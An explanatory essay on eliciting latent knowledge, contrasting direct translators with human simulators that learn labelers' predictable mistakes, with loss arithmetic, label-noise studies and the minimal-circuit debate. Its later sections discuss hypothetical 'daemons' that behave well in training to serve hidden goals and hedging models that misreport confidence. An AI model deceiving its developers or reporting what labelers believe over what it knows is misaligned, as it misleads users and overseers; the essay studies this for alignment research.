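# Why question answerers trained on fallible human labels learn the labelers' mistakes

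## Two ways a question answerer can fit human labels

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a model that answers questions. Developers collect questions, people write down answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. Each recorded answer is a label, and the person or process that produced it is the labeler. Labelers make mistakes, and the algorithm has no other source of correct answers. Some of these mistakes are random, but others follow a pattern, and a model that learns the pattern can match the labels better than a model that always answers correctly. This problem matters most when the model has information that its labelers lack, because that is when people most want a truthful answer from it.

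### Christiano's setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), described the problem in 2021 with a simple setup. A model receives video of the recent past, from time t₀ to t₁, and a question in ordinary language about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People answer such questions about the period from t₁ to t₂, and the developers train the model on the resulting triples of video, question and answer. Suppose the model learns a good world model during training, meaning an internal representation it can use to predict what is likely to happen. It still has to turn that representation into an answer, and two quite different designs could do this.

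A direct translator translates between the world model and human language. When someone asks about Alice, it finds Alice in the world model and reports what is there. A human simulator uses the world model to predict which answer the labelers would write down, and gives that answer. It can do this because a good enough world model also covers the people who write the labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use these two names in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They describe the translator as giving what the human should believe, and the simulator as giving what the human would believe after watching the footage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under evaluators of varying quality, still uses these names to explain the problem.

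Suppose that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and that the world model predicts it. The labelers will not find out, because the threat reaches Alice off camera and she keeps quiet. The direct translator answers yes when asked whether anyone is blackmailing Alice. The human simulator has the same prediction but answers no, because it also predicts that the labelers will notice nothing.

Christiano's companion post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives a workable test for whether a model "knows" about the blackmail. If a model uses information to do its main task well, it should also use that information when it answers questions. For example, a model that buys a stock because it expects a merger should mention the merger.

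The table compares the two designs on four cases, assuming that the world model always has the facts right and the simulator predicts the labeler perfectly. The chairs example is also Christiano's.

| What happens | Recorded label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens Alice, and the video shows an ordinary day | No blackmail | No blackmail | No blackmail |
| Someone threatens Alice in front of the camera | Blackmail | Blackmail | Blackmail |
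| Someone threatens Alice off camera, and she hides it | No blackmail | Blackmail | No blackmail |
| A room holds three chairs, one of them hidden from a labeler who glances in | Two chairs | Three chairs | Two chairs |

No amount of data from cases like the top two rows can distinguish the two designs. They give different answers only when the labeler is wrong, whether because a blackmailer deliberately deceived the labeler or because the labeler didn't look carefully.

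Christiano and colleagues also show how each design might compute its answer. In their example, an AI runs a vault that guards a diamond, and people judge its plans by looking at predicted camera footage. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator computes the human's variable from the AI's by finding the point where the diamond is and checking which of the human's options covers that point. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the AI's net, because those are all the human sees, and infers the rest as the human would. In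 a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, both answer that the diamond is on its pedestal when it is, but only the translator answers no when the diamond only appears to be there.

A direct translator can still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people tend to confuse. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. The direct translator is honest, but if its world model misses the third chair, it will answer "two" like everyone else.

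Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator" because the labeler may be an automated check rather than a person. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training data is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The difference appears later, on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

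### Loss, and two kinds of error

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's answer fits the label. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, over many examples, to lower the average loss. For models that give probabilities, the usual loss is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is 3 bits if the model gave the label a probability of 1/8, and zero if it was certain of the label.

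In the hidden blackmail example, the label is "no". A direct translator that puts 7/8 on blackmail puts only 1/8 on the label, so it has a loss of 3 bits. A human simulator that puts 7/8 on "no" has a loss of about 0.19 bits. The formula has no term for what happened to Alice. If the labeler had noticed the blackmail, both designs would have put 7/8 on the label and had the same loss of about 0.19 bits.

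How much this matters over a whole training set depends on the kind of error. Systematic errors can be predicted from the input, while random errors can't. If labelers overlook chairs behind other furniture, their errors are systematic, because anyone who has the video and knows about this habit can predict which labels will be wrong. A labeler who accidentally presses the wrong button on one yes-or-no question in twenty makes random errors. The human simulator can't predict which labels these will affect, so the best it can do is put 95% probability on the correct answer. A direct translator that hedges by the same fixed amount does equally well, so random errors give the simulator no advantage.

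Popular versions of the argument tend to omit the condition that the model must be able to learn the mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a long list of correct answers with one mistake. The whole list fits the rule "tell what the questioner thinks is true" but not "tell the truth." This holds if the mistake reflects something the questioner believes and the model can infer that belief. A typo fits neither rule. Friedl and colleagues write of "learnable" mistakes, a useful term because it excludes patterns that exist in the data but that the model is too weak to find.

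Some experimental evidence supports treating the two kinds of error differently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the share of probability each model gave the correct solution, as against all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. An 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% when the errors in its training data were random. When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently to every problem of a type, a model of that size scored 48.8%, showing no preference for the correct solutions.

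The result did not hold in every test. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and a false rule of a different construction lost to the correct answer, which was preferred 55.6% of the time. The closest match to the labeler's case is another of Krestnikov's tests, on models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters. When a model could learn which wrong answer the data would pair with each problem, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. Even then, the correct solution kept more probability than the particular wrong one in the data. His models also saw a right answer beside every wrong one, whereas a mistaken label usually appears without the correct one.

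### Short models, fast models and circuits

Many different models can fit the same labels with equal loss, and which one training produces depends on the biases of the training procedure. Theorists usually study two idealized biases. A simplicity prior favors the model with the shortest description, and a speed prior favors the model that does the least computation. These can be very different models. For example, a program that opens a lock by trying every combination is short but takes a very long time to run, while a table of the combinations for every lock in the city is enormous but gives its answer at once.

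Christiano illustrated how simplicity could favor the human simulator with invented figures, in which the world model takes a trillion bits to describe, the direct translator adds 10,000 bits, and the human simulator adds 1,000. The translator is longer because it must encode what the words of a language mean. The simulator only has to locate the description of what ends up in the training set, which the world model already contains. With those figures, a pure simplicity prior selects the simulator even if every label is correct. Nobody has measured the real quantities. A preference for speed might favor the translator, because the simulator has to work through a labeler's reasoning on every question, which takes computation.

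To define "least computation" exactly, theorists often replace programs with circuits. A circuit is a fixed, loop-free network of logic gates, each of which performs a simple operation such as "and", "or" or "not". For example, if three cameras A, B and C each report whether a door is open, a circuit can compute the majority verdict with four gates, as (A and B) or (C and (A or B)). A circuit's size is its number of gates. Because there are no loops, each gate runs once per question, so the size also measures the work done. A short program that repeats one step a billion times becomes a circuit with billions of gates, so preferring small circuits is much more like preferring fast programs than preferring short ones.

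The minimal circuit for a task is the one that meets a required standard with the fewest gates. One way to set the standard is to choose a probability distribution over inputs and a rule that scores each answer between −1 and 1, then admit only circuits whose expected score is at least zero. Real training does not search for minimal circuits. In *Open question*, his post asking what minimal circuits would be like, Christiano acknowledged that almost all realistic learning procedures are strongly biased towards simplicity. He thought the question was worth answering because of the tools needed to answer it.

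### Questions with a right answer

The contrast between translator and simulator applies only to questions whose answer does not depend on who is answering. Christiano and colleagues keep to plain matters of fact, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room. One commenter on Christiano's 2021 proposal gave "Is this good art?" as a question that can't be answered without knowing about the respondent, so a human simulator is the correct design for it. Open-ended questions are difficult for a different reason. "What happened yesterday?" has a huge number of honest answers, and to match the one a labeler wrote, a model must predict the labeler even if the labeler made no mistake. The argument about errors is therefore clearest for closed questions, such as those that ask for a yes or no, a count, or a choice from a fixed list. Friedl and colleagues build this restriction into their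 definitions by having each question ask for the value of a variable that the model and its developers both recognize. They acknowledge that a very advanced model might have no such variable.

Another commenter doubted the contrast. The commenter argued that Christiano had given no way to tell "real" answers from others, and that since people set up the whole exercise, any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. The only choice would then be between imitating people directly and imitating them indirectly. Christiano partly agreed, saying he did not think anyone has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But he replied that everyone grants that people can be mistaken or manipulated, which is enough to make copying their answers different from answering well. He gave the example of a model that reports that no one entered a data center when, by its own account of events, someone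 entered, got control of the drives that held the surveillance logs and altered the logs to remove every trace.

The commenter answered that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorized person". It might, and that is a good reason to word questions carefully. But the intruder who rewrote the logs counts under either reading, and the commenter agreed that the distinction rules out plainly wrong answers of that sort. The objection has force in borderline cases, but neither the blackmail nor the missing chair is close to borderline.

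According to the argument from label errors, wherever the input predicts some of the labelers' mistakes, the human simulator, which predicts what a labeler would say, can reach a lower loss than the direct translator, which reports what the model has worked out. Training that drives the loss low enough therefore ends in a model that copies the mistakes. One hope is that a small or fast circuit would act as a direct translator, because it would have no gates to spare for predicting what a labeler would say. This hope grows out of Christiano's suspicion in *Open question* that the fastest way to solve a problem involves no daemon, a part of the model that pursues its own goal and predicts well only because that serves the goal.

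## The case that label errors favor copying the labeler

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives two separate reasons why training might produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator. First, simulation may be simpler to specify, because a good world model already models people. Second, simulation fits the labels better whenever people make predictable errors.

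The argument from the difficulty of translation holds even if every label is correct, but it fails if someone finds an easy way to translate. The argument from fit depends on label errors and holds however easy translation is. Christiano argued that if developers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing clever to fix or ignore them, training ends at the simulator no matter how good the training procedure's inductive bias is (its built-in preference among models that fit the data equally well). Even a small advantage for the simulator, he wrote, dominates once the dataset is large enough.

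Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had described the root of the problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, one person takes a strawberry from a farm and puts it on a pedestal. A second person identifies it and presses a button to label it a positive example. The developers want the model to learn about strawberries, but their data record only button presses. Yudkowsky concluded that the best possible predictor of those presses will always include a model of the person making them. A strawberry detector predicts the presses equally well if that person never makes a mistake, but less well if the person makes predictable mistakes.

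### Why the lowest loss belongs to the labels

The claim follows from a short calculation. Let x be an input, meaning a question together with the video or other evidence that comes with it. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a labeler records the answer y, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. The log loss on a recorded label y is −log₂ q(y|x), so the expected loss on input x is:

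−Σ p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Each sum runs over the possible answers. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input. It does not contain q, so it is the same for every model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the labels, which is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting q when the labels follow p.

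The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. If labelers record an answer with probability p and the model gives it probability q, then setting t = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over answers gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p. The right side is at most zero because the probabilities p add up to one and the probabilities q cannot add up to more. The left side is the negative of the KL divergence, up to a constant factor that depends on the base of the logarithm. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if the model gives every answer the same probability as labelers do. The excess loss is this divergence averaged over all inputs.

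Suppose a room has three chairs, one of them behind the sofa, and labelers who glance in write "two" 90% of the time and "three" 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies has an expected loss of 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of the labels, so it has no excess loss. A translator that assigns 90% probability to "three" and 10% to "two" has an expected loss of 3.005 bits, so its excess loss is 2.536 bits.

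The best predictor therefore reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. The calculation doesn't establish how it does so, and a model might reproduce the mistakes without working through any person's reasoning.

### How long a head start lasts

A training procedure might still favor the translator strongly enough to outweigh some excess loss. Both the preference and the loss can be measured in bits. If a prior favors the translator by 10 bits, the translator starts out 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable as the simulator. Each labeled question then multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assigned to the label, which subtracts the translator's excess loss on that question from its advantage in bits. The simulator becomes more probable once the translator's total excess loss exceeds its initial advantage.

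In Christiano's invented figures, the simulator took 9,000 fewer bits to describe than the translator. Suppose instead that the prior favors the translator by 9,000 bits. Suppose also that labelers answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and that the simulator predicts every label with certainty. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

The simulator has no loss. The translator's best fixed hedge is to put 95% on the truth for every question. It then loses 0.074 bits on each correct label and 4.32 bits on each wrong one, for an average of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits a question. At that rate, the 9,000-bit head start is gone after about 31,400 questions. The table repeats the calculation for cleaner labels, using the translator's best fixed hedge each time.

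| Share of labels that are wrong | Translator's loss per question | Questions until the simulator overtakes | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 bits | about 31,400 | about 1,570 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | about 111,400 | about 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 789,000 | about 790 |

If the labels contain one-fiftieth as many errors, the simulator needs only about twenty-five times as many questions to overtake the translator, because the translator loses more bits per wrong label when wrong labels are rare. At a 5% error rate it loses 5.7 bits for every wrong label in the data, and at 0.1% it loses 11.4. A translator trained on cleaner labels puts more of its probability on the truth, which leaves less for the wrong label. Overconfidence increases the loss. With 5% of labels wrong, a translator that puts 99.9% on the truth loses about 0.5 bits a question, and the simulator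 overtakes it after about 18,000 questions.

The change is also abrupt. The two models are equally probable at the crossover, but about 35 more questions, at 0.286 bits each, add 10 bits and make the odds a thousand to one for the simulator.

A larger head start delays this proportionally, so 18,000 bits would last for about 62,800 questions at the 5% error rate. Any fixed head start eventually runs out, because its weight per question shrinks as the data grow. Over a million questions, 9,000 bits average 0.009 bits each. A penalty applied to each question, such as one on computation, would not shrink this way.

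Christiano and colleagues point out that any arbitrariness in human answers, even correct ones, favors the simulator when training rewards exact prediction. Suppose that labelers always choose between two equally correct wordings, and that the simulator can predict which one they will pick. A translator that gives each wording a probability of one half loses a full bit on every question. It uses up its 9,000 bits after 9,000 questions, much sooner than it would if 5% of the labels were mistakes. The pressure to learn the labelers' habits is the same as with mistakes, but the problem is milder because a translator could learn their style without saying anything false.

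Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat label errors as the lesser obstacle. They argue that ordinary training could produce the simulator even from perfect data, so its preference for simulators has to change in any case. A method that favors the translator when the labels are perfect would, they say, also tolerate a small rate of error, which they call a "margin of error". In their cautious example, a method that needs only 10,000 questions to learn the translator can clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At that rate the training set would probably contain no mistakes. The table suggests that a 9,000-bit head start could outweigh hundreds of mistakes, but the example assumes a head start of that size. They report that Yudkowsky worried more about the labels, particularly for very powerful systems.

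One commenter on Christiano's 2021 proposal doubted that "spending bits" describes real training, because neural networks learn by gradually adjusting continuous parameters rather than picking programs from a list. Christiano responded by treating training approximately as fitting the data under a penalty for moving the parameters far from their starting values. Mathematically, this penalty is a prior that favors networks close to the starting point. The penalty for reaching a given network does not grow with the data, so more data outweighs it in the same way. This makes the form of the argument plausible for neural networks, but the question counts in the table do not predict when an actual network would switch.

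### When people err at random

The simulator's advantage came from predicting which labels would be wrong. That advantage disappears when labelers answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly at random, because those errors can't be predicted. Every model's average log loss is then at least 0.286 bits per question, the entropy of the labels given the true answers. A translator that assigns 95% probability to the true answer reaches this minimum, so its head start over the simulator never shrinks.

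Training on such labels can also produce a model that is more accurate than the labelers. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time, even though the labelers were right only 95% of the time. If it samples its answers from its probabilities, it makes as many mistakes as they did. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives this as the first of five reasons for superhuman performance. Answers vary a lot between people and between one person's attempts, so a model that always gives the same answer has an advantage, much as the average of many guesses usually beats a single guess. Averaging does not correct systematic errors, however. If a hundred labelers all overlook the chair behind the sofa and answer two, their average is also two.

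Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated how much random label error a learner can tolerate when a question has more than two possible answers. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the correct answer remains the most common label until the error rate reaches (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers, this threshold is 90%, the rate at which the correct answer and each of the nine wrong ones get 10% of the labels. If all the errors go to the same wrong answer, the threshold drops to 50%. So it matters how often labelers make the same mistake, as well as how often they are wrong.

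A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if the input determines the correct answer, the lowest-loss model ranks the wrong one first only where labelers err more than half the time on that kind of input. An overall error rate of 5% doesn't rule this out, because the mistakes may be concentrated in certain kinds of input rather than scattered. If 10% of all labels are wrong and every mistake falls within one eighth of the inputs, labelers are wrong 80% of the time on those inputs, and the best predictor of their labels gives the wrong answer there too.

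Oyen and colleagues tested this on artificial data, points on a plane in up to ten overlapping groups. They trained a small neural network on corrupted labels and tested it against the true ones. When the errors were spread evenly, the network stayed accurate up to roughly the predicted threshold. The most damaging errors assigned the clearest cases, the points furthest from any boundary between groups, to the next most likely group. These errors lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Real labelers probably don't make mistakes in such an adversarial pattern. But a hidden chair is a case of the same type, since it is clear to the model and people consistently mislabel it.

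When the input leaves the truth uncertain, the most likely label may not be the most likely true answer, even if most labelers are right. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives the exact conditions under which the two match, allowing the error rate to depend on both the input and the correct answer. They match at any error rate below half if labelers mistake a true "yes" for "no" as often as they mistake a true "no" for "yes", but they can differ at lower rates if one mistake is more common than the other.

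For instance, suppose that when Alice appears in a certain kind of footage, there is a 60% chance that someone is blackmailing her. The labelers miss 30% of blackmail cases and never report blackmail that isn't happening. They therefore mislabel only 18% of such footage (60% × 30%), but they write "blackmail" for 42% of it (60% × 70%). The lowest-loss model then answers that nobody is blackmailing her, even though someone probably is.

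Nobody could detect this problem from the labels alone, because the same 42% would appear if blackmail really happened in 42% of such cases and the labelers never missed it. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when the error rates are unknown, developers can recover the best rule for predicting the truth only for yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally common. For any other question, they need to know something about how their labelers err.

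Cannings and colleagues also found a limit on how much random errors slow learning. If a classifier's error rate in predicting labels is slightly above the best achievable, its error rate on the truth exceeds the best achievable by at most that excess divided by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the random error rate. The bound is about 1.1 times the excess when 5% of labels are wrong, 2.5 times at 30% and 10 times at 45%. Random errors in fewer than half the labels therefore don't change which classifier is best, but they make it harder to learn.

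Their simulations supported this for two methods but not for a third. They drew points from two overlapping groups, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. A method that uses the labels of the nearest training points and one that looks for the best dividing line both performed well, especially with large samples. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that assumes each group has a bell-shaped distribution, remained worse than the best possible rule however much data it had, because flipped labels mix the two groups and break that assumption. The guarantee about random errors applies to learners flexible enough to match the labels they are given.

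### Hedging on questions people find hard

A translator that can identify the kinds of questions people struggle with can lower its loss by hedging on those and being confident elsewhere. The table shows how the earlier example, with 5% of labels predictably wrong and a 9,000-bit head start, changes as the translator gets better at locating the mistakes.

| What the translator knows about the mistakes | Probability it puts on the truth | Loss per question | Questions until the simulator overtakes |
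|---|---|---|---|
| How common they are overall | 95% everywhere | 0.286 bits | about 31,400 |
| That they all fall within one fifth of the questions | 75% in that fifth, 100% elsewhere | 0.162 bits | about 55,500 |
| Exactly which questions they affect | 50% on those questions, 100% elsewhere | 0.05 bits | 180,000 |

A translator that hedges well keeps its head start almost six times as long and still never ranks a falsehood above the truth. It remains honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the answer the model considers most probable. However, it misreports its confidence to users, for example by putting only 50% on there being three chairs when it is sure there are three.

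The translator can't close the gap completely. By definition, it never ranks a wrong answer above the truth, so it can give a wrong label a probability of at most one half, and it loses at least one bit whenever the label is wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, it loses at least 0.05 bits per question on average. The simulator avoids this loss by ranking the wrong answer first.

Hedging also requires much of the knowledge needed for simulation. People and the model often find different questions hard. A model that has worked out the layout of the room may easily detect a hidden chair, so its own uncertainty gives it no reason to hedge. To hedge here, it has to know that people tend to overlook chairs behind sofas. In the last row of the table, the model knows exactly which labels will be wrong, which on a yes-or-no question is the same as knowing every label. A model that hedges this well can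 copy the labelers, and doing so would lower its loss.

On questions where labelers are wrong less than half the time, even given everything the model can see, a translator can reach the lowest possible loss by hedging. Suppose labelers miss the hidden chair in 30% of rooms of a certain kind, and nothing distinguishes the rooms where they miss it. The lowest-loss model puts 70% on the correct count. A translator with the right hedge does the same, so training on the labels for such questions doesn't favor replacing it.

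### What the argument requires

The model copies mistakes only if it can predict them from its input, so more detailed data can make it copy errors that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose one labeler in five always misreads a certain gauge and the other four always read it correctly, so that 20% of the labels on that gauge are wrong. If the model sees only the question, its top answer is the correct reading. If the training data also record who answered each question, the lowest-loss model repeats the misreading whenever that labeler's name appears with a question about the gauge.

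The model must also be able to predict the mistakes. With the hidden chair, it must know both that the chair is there and that the labeler missed it. If the model has missed the chair as well, the translator and the simulator both answer "two", and the label favors neither. If it has found the chair but can't tell which labelers would overlook it, a translator that hedges can match the simulator. Christiano likewise wrote that he was worried only about mistakes the model understands. By this standard a more capable model is at greater risk, because it can foresee more of its labelers' mistakes.

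A large network can memorize individual wrong labels in its training set, including typos that follow no pattern. This lowers its loss on those examples but doesn't help with new questions. The derivation concerns expected loss on new questions from the same source, where only mistakes that follow a pattern give the simulator an advantage.

Finally, the questions people ask after training must resemble those in the training set. The excess loss is an average over training inputs, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs. A kind of question that never occurs has no weight, so a model can answer it any way without changing the loss. But the danger Christiano describes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* lies mostly in such questions, which people couldn't have answered on their own. The argument from label errors shows that a model with low enough loss will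 overlook hidden chairs if its labelers predictably did. Whether the same model would report a kind of blackmail that never came up in training depends on how it generalizes, which its training loss doesn't determine.

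## The case that the smallest or fastest circuit answers honestly

One way to influence how a model generalizes is to prefer models that do little computation. Christiano raised the idea in 2018 to address daemons rather than labelers' mistakes. A daemon might predict well only because it has worked out that the search selects good predictors, and then use its outputs against the developers once conditions change.

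Christiano was fairly sure that this would happen with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. He blamed "too much compute." With no limit on running time, a very short program can produce a capable agent with goals of its own.

### Skipping to "yes"

Suppose a daemon uses 1,000 gates to work out tomorrow's weather and another 200 to decide whether an accurate forecast serves its goal. On every input that counts towards its score, the 200 gates output "yes." Replacing them with a constant "yes" leaves a circuit of about 1,000 gates that gives the same forecasts and can never decide against giving them, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit for the task. Christiano conjectured that a minimal circuit is never a daemon. His intuition was that a daemon that predicts well must contain a part that does the predicting,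 and that part is smaller than the whole daemon.

A proof is hard to find because a daemon's reasoning about its goal could be tangled up with its forecasting, or even cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit. One commenter replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, whether or not anyone can find it efficiently. That is true, but the obvious way to prove that it exists is to explain how to build it.

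Christiano's example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior "at some level of accuracy." The level matters because the smallest circuit that is right 95% of the time may be quite different from the smallest one that is always right. A commenter gave the example of predicting a powerful agent whose behavior includes some random noise. The smallest circuit that predicts the agent well enough won't memorize the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent itself does.

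Another commenter brought up human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want tasty food and friends, because pursuing those directly takes less computation than working out how to leave the most descendants. A minimal circuit might take the same shortcut and keep pursuing such goals in an environment where they no longer help. Christiano agreed that this was important and said his argument plausibly covers only daemons that pursue the training objective as a means to some further end.

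Some tasks also require a daemon. A circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves, for example, probably has to contain something like the opponent. A later restatement of the conjecture, in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, therefore covers only tasks that do not require deception. It claims that, among programs that perform equally well, the one that is minimal by a measure of speed is not deceptive.

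### Hubinger's counterexample

Evan Hubinger argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He acknowledged one reason it might hold, which is that a deceptive model has to spend time repeatedly checking whether training is over and an honest model doesn't. But he objected that a circuit may contain a procedure for learning how to do its task rather than a fixed way of doing it.

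Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, a distribution over starting states, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. He considers the smallest circuit whose average reward over a set of such tasks reaches some threshold. He assumes that this circuit, called the searcher here, searches for a policy that does well on whichever task it is given, and then runs that policy. He also assumes that on one task in the set the search returns a deceptive policy.

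We can merge the tasks into a single task that contains all their states. Each run picks an original task at random and starts there. Actions and rewards are unchanged, and no action leads from one original task into another. A circuit's expected reward on the merged task is then its average reward over the original set, so the same circuits reach the threshold and the searcher is still the smallest of them. Whenever a run starts in the bad task, the searcher finds and runs the deceptive policy. The merged task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

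The merging step shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task also has a misbehaving minimal circuit. A commenter noticed that the proof uses no fact about deception, so it would work for any property of a circuit's behavior, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed, but said he described the search because it makes the assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on whether small circuits would search and whether their searches would find deceptive policies.

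A circuit that handles many tasks can be smaller if it searches for policies instead of storing them, because a learning procedure has a fixed size while a list of stored policies grows with the number of tasks. Suppose each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learner takes 5 million. The learner is then smaller once there are more than 5,000 tasks. But a fast search for a working policy needn't find the fastest policy, just as a programmer with only an hour writes whatever program is easiest to write. Hubinger expects a fast search to favor policies that are simple to specify. This raises the same problem as Solomonoff induction, since many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple goals that nobody intended. The preference for small circuits limits the searcher's own gates but doesn't affect which policy it chooses among those it has room to run.

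Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee." His minimal circuit, in a sense, searches for a policy that solves the task, but it isn't rewarded for finding a minimal one.

### Why not write the policy in?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the smallest circuit would not need to search. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. The hope was that minimal circuits contain no unnecessary computation, and by the same reasoning, a minimal circuit should contain the result of the search instead of running it. It could use a series of "if" tests to identify the task and then run a ready-made policy for it.

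Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to save on width (the number of gates working side by side) as well as depth (the length of the chain from input to output). A giant table of answers is shallow but enormously wide. He added that even if only speed counts, tables fail for large enough families of tasks. For example, if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function the circuit is given, he would be surprised if anything beat a search such as gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill.

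Shah conceded that a table can't handle unlimited inputs, though he noted that real inputs are always finite. He still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good direct methods, and saw learning as what people do when they don't know enough to write those methods down. Neither of them settled the matter, and the answer may depend on the tasks. Recognizing images from a training set supplied with each question seems to call for learning, but playing a fixed list of board games might not.

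The exchange also exposed a difference between small circuits and fast programs. A program that can jump straight to one entry in a table can be very fast even if the table is huge. A circuit can't jump, so every entry adds to its size and is processed for every question. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger for small circuits than for fast programs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) likewise treats running time, circuit size and circuit depth as different priors, without endorsing his proof.

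Christiano found the counterexample reasonably convincing, but in 2021 he asked whether the search for minimal circuits itself caused the problem. If that search is safe and the danger comes from a less careful search inside the circuit, developers could try to make the inner search follow the same rules.

Christiano described how this might work. Suppose penalizing computation makes the outer search safe. The model it produces has to forecast something decades away, and does so with an unsafe search for a smaller model that fits some past data. People can't check the forecast, so they judge it by how it was made. Evaluators who understood the reasons for the safe method would trust the forecast more if the model had used that method to find its smaller model. Their judgments would then push the model towards searching safely. This requires the safe method to perform about as well as the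 unsafe one, and he thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed penalty could be applied recursively in this way. Still, he didn't think the counterexample was enough to abandon speed penalties.

### Two meanings of deception

By the time he wrote that comment, Christiano was thinking about honest answers, and "deception" had started to cover two different things. A daemon deceives in the ordinary sense, by behaving well in training to serve a hidden goal. A human simulator has no goal to hide and answers the same way during training and afterwards. When a commenter said one of Christiano's proposals was meant to keep a question answerer from being deceptive, he replied that he was mostly worried that it would share machinery with a model of humans and so generalize as a human would. He wrote that one could call that deception, but he thought it "a somewhat simpler phenomenon."

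The conjecture about daemons could therefore be true while the smallest circuit still answers "two" about a room with three chairs. The argument for the conjecture relies on removing the gates that work out whether to cooperate. A human simulator has no such gates, and it needs the ones that work out what the labeler noticed to produce its answers. To rule out the simulator, someone would have to show that translating takes fewer gates than simulating, which has nothing to do with hidden motives. That proof would not rule out daemons, since a daemon can answer truthfully for as long as that serves its goals.

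### A small reader for a large predictor

Christiano's proposal for question answering starts with a model F already trained to predict Y from X, such as later video from earlier video. Let Z be all of F's activations, the intermediate values it computes while making a prediction. The developers then train an extractor E to answer questions from Z, with strong pressure to use as little computation as possible. If F simulates low-level physics, for example, E needs a cat detector that works on simulated physical states instead of pixels.

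The hope is that E can read F's knowledge quickly, because F has to read it too. If F reasons by writing down statements in some internal language and drawing conclusions from them, it must have a fast way of reading that language. Running F's model of a person would take extra computation, so Christiano expected E not to do it. He also named an alternative that takes little computation, writing facts about how humans answer directly into E, but this falls short of guaranteeing honesty.

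He described the idea as "kind of silly" but worth exploring, and listed ways it could fail. F may already have computed what a labeler would say, perhaps because someone in the scene is thinking about that very question. E then needs the least computation if it looks up that result. An adversary could also arrange this deliberately. F has no access to the question E will get, but if F predicts an adversary who writes out a long description of the scene in plain English, E only has to find the relevant sentence.

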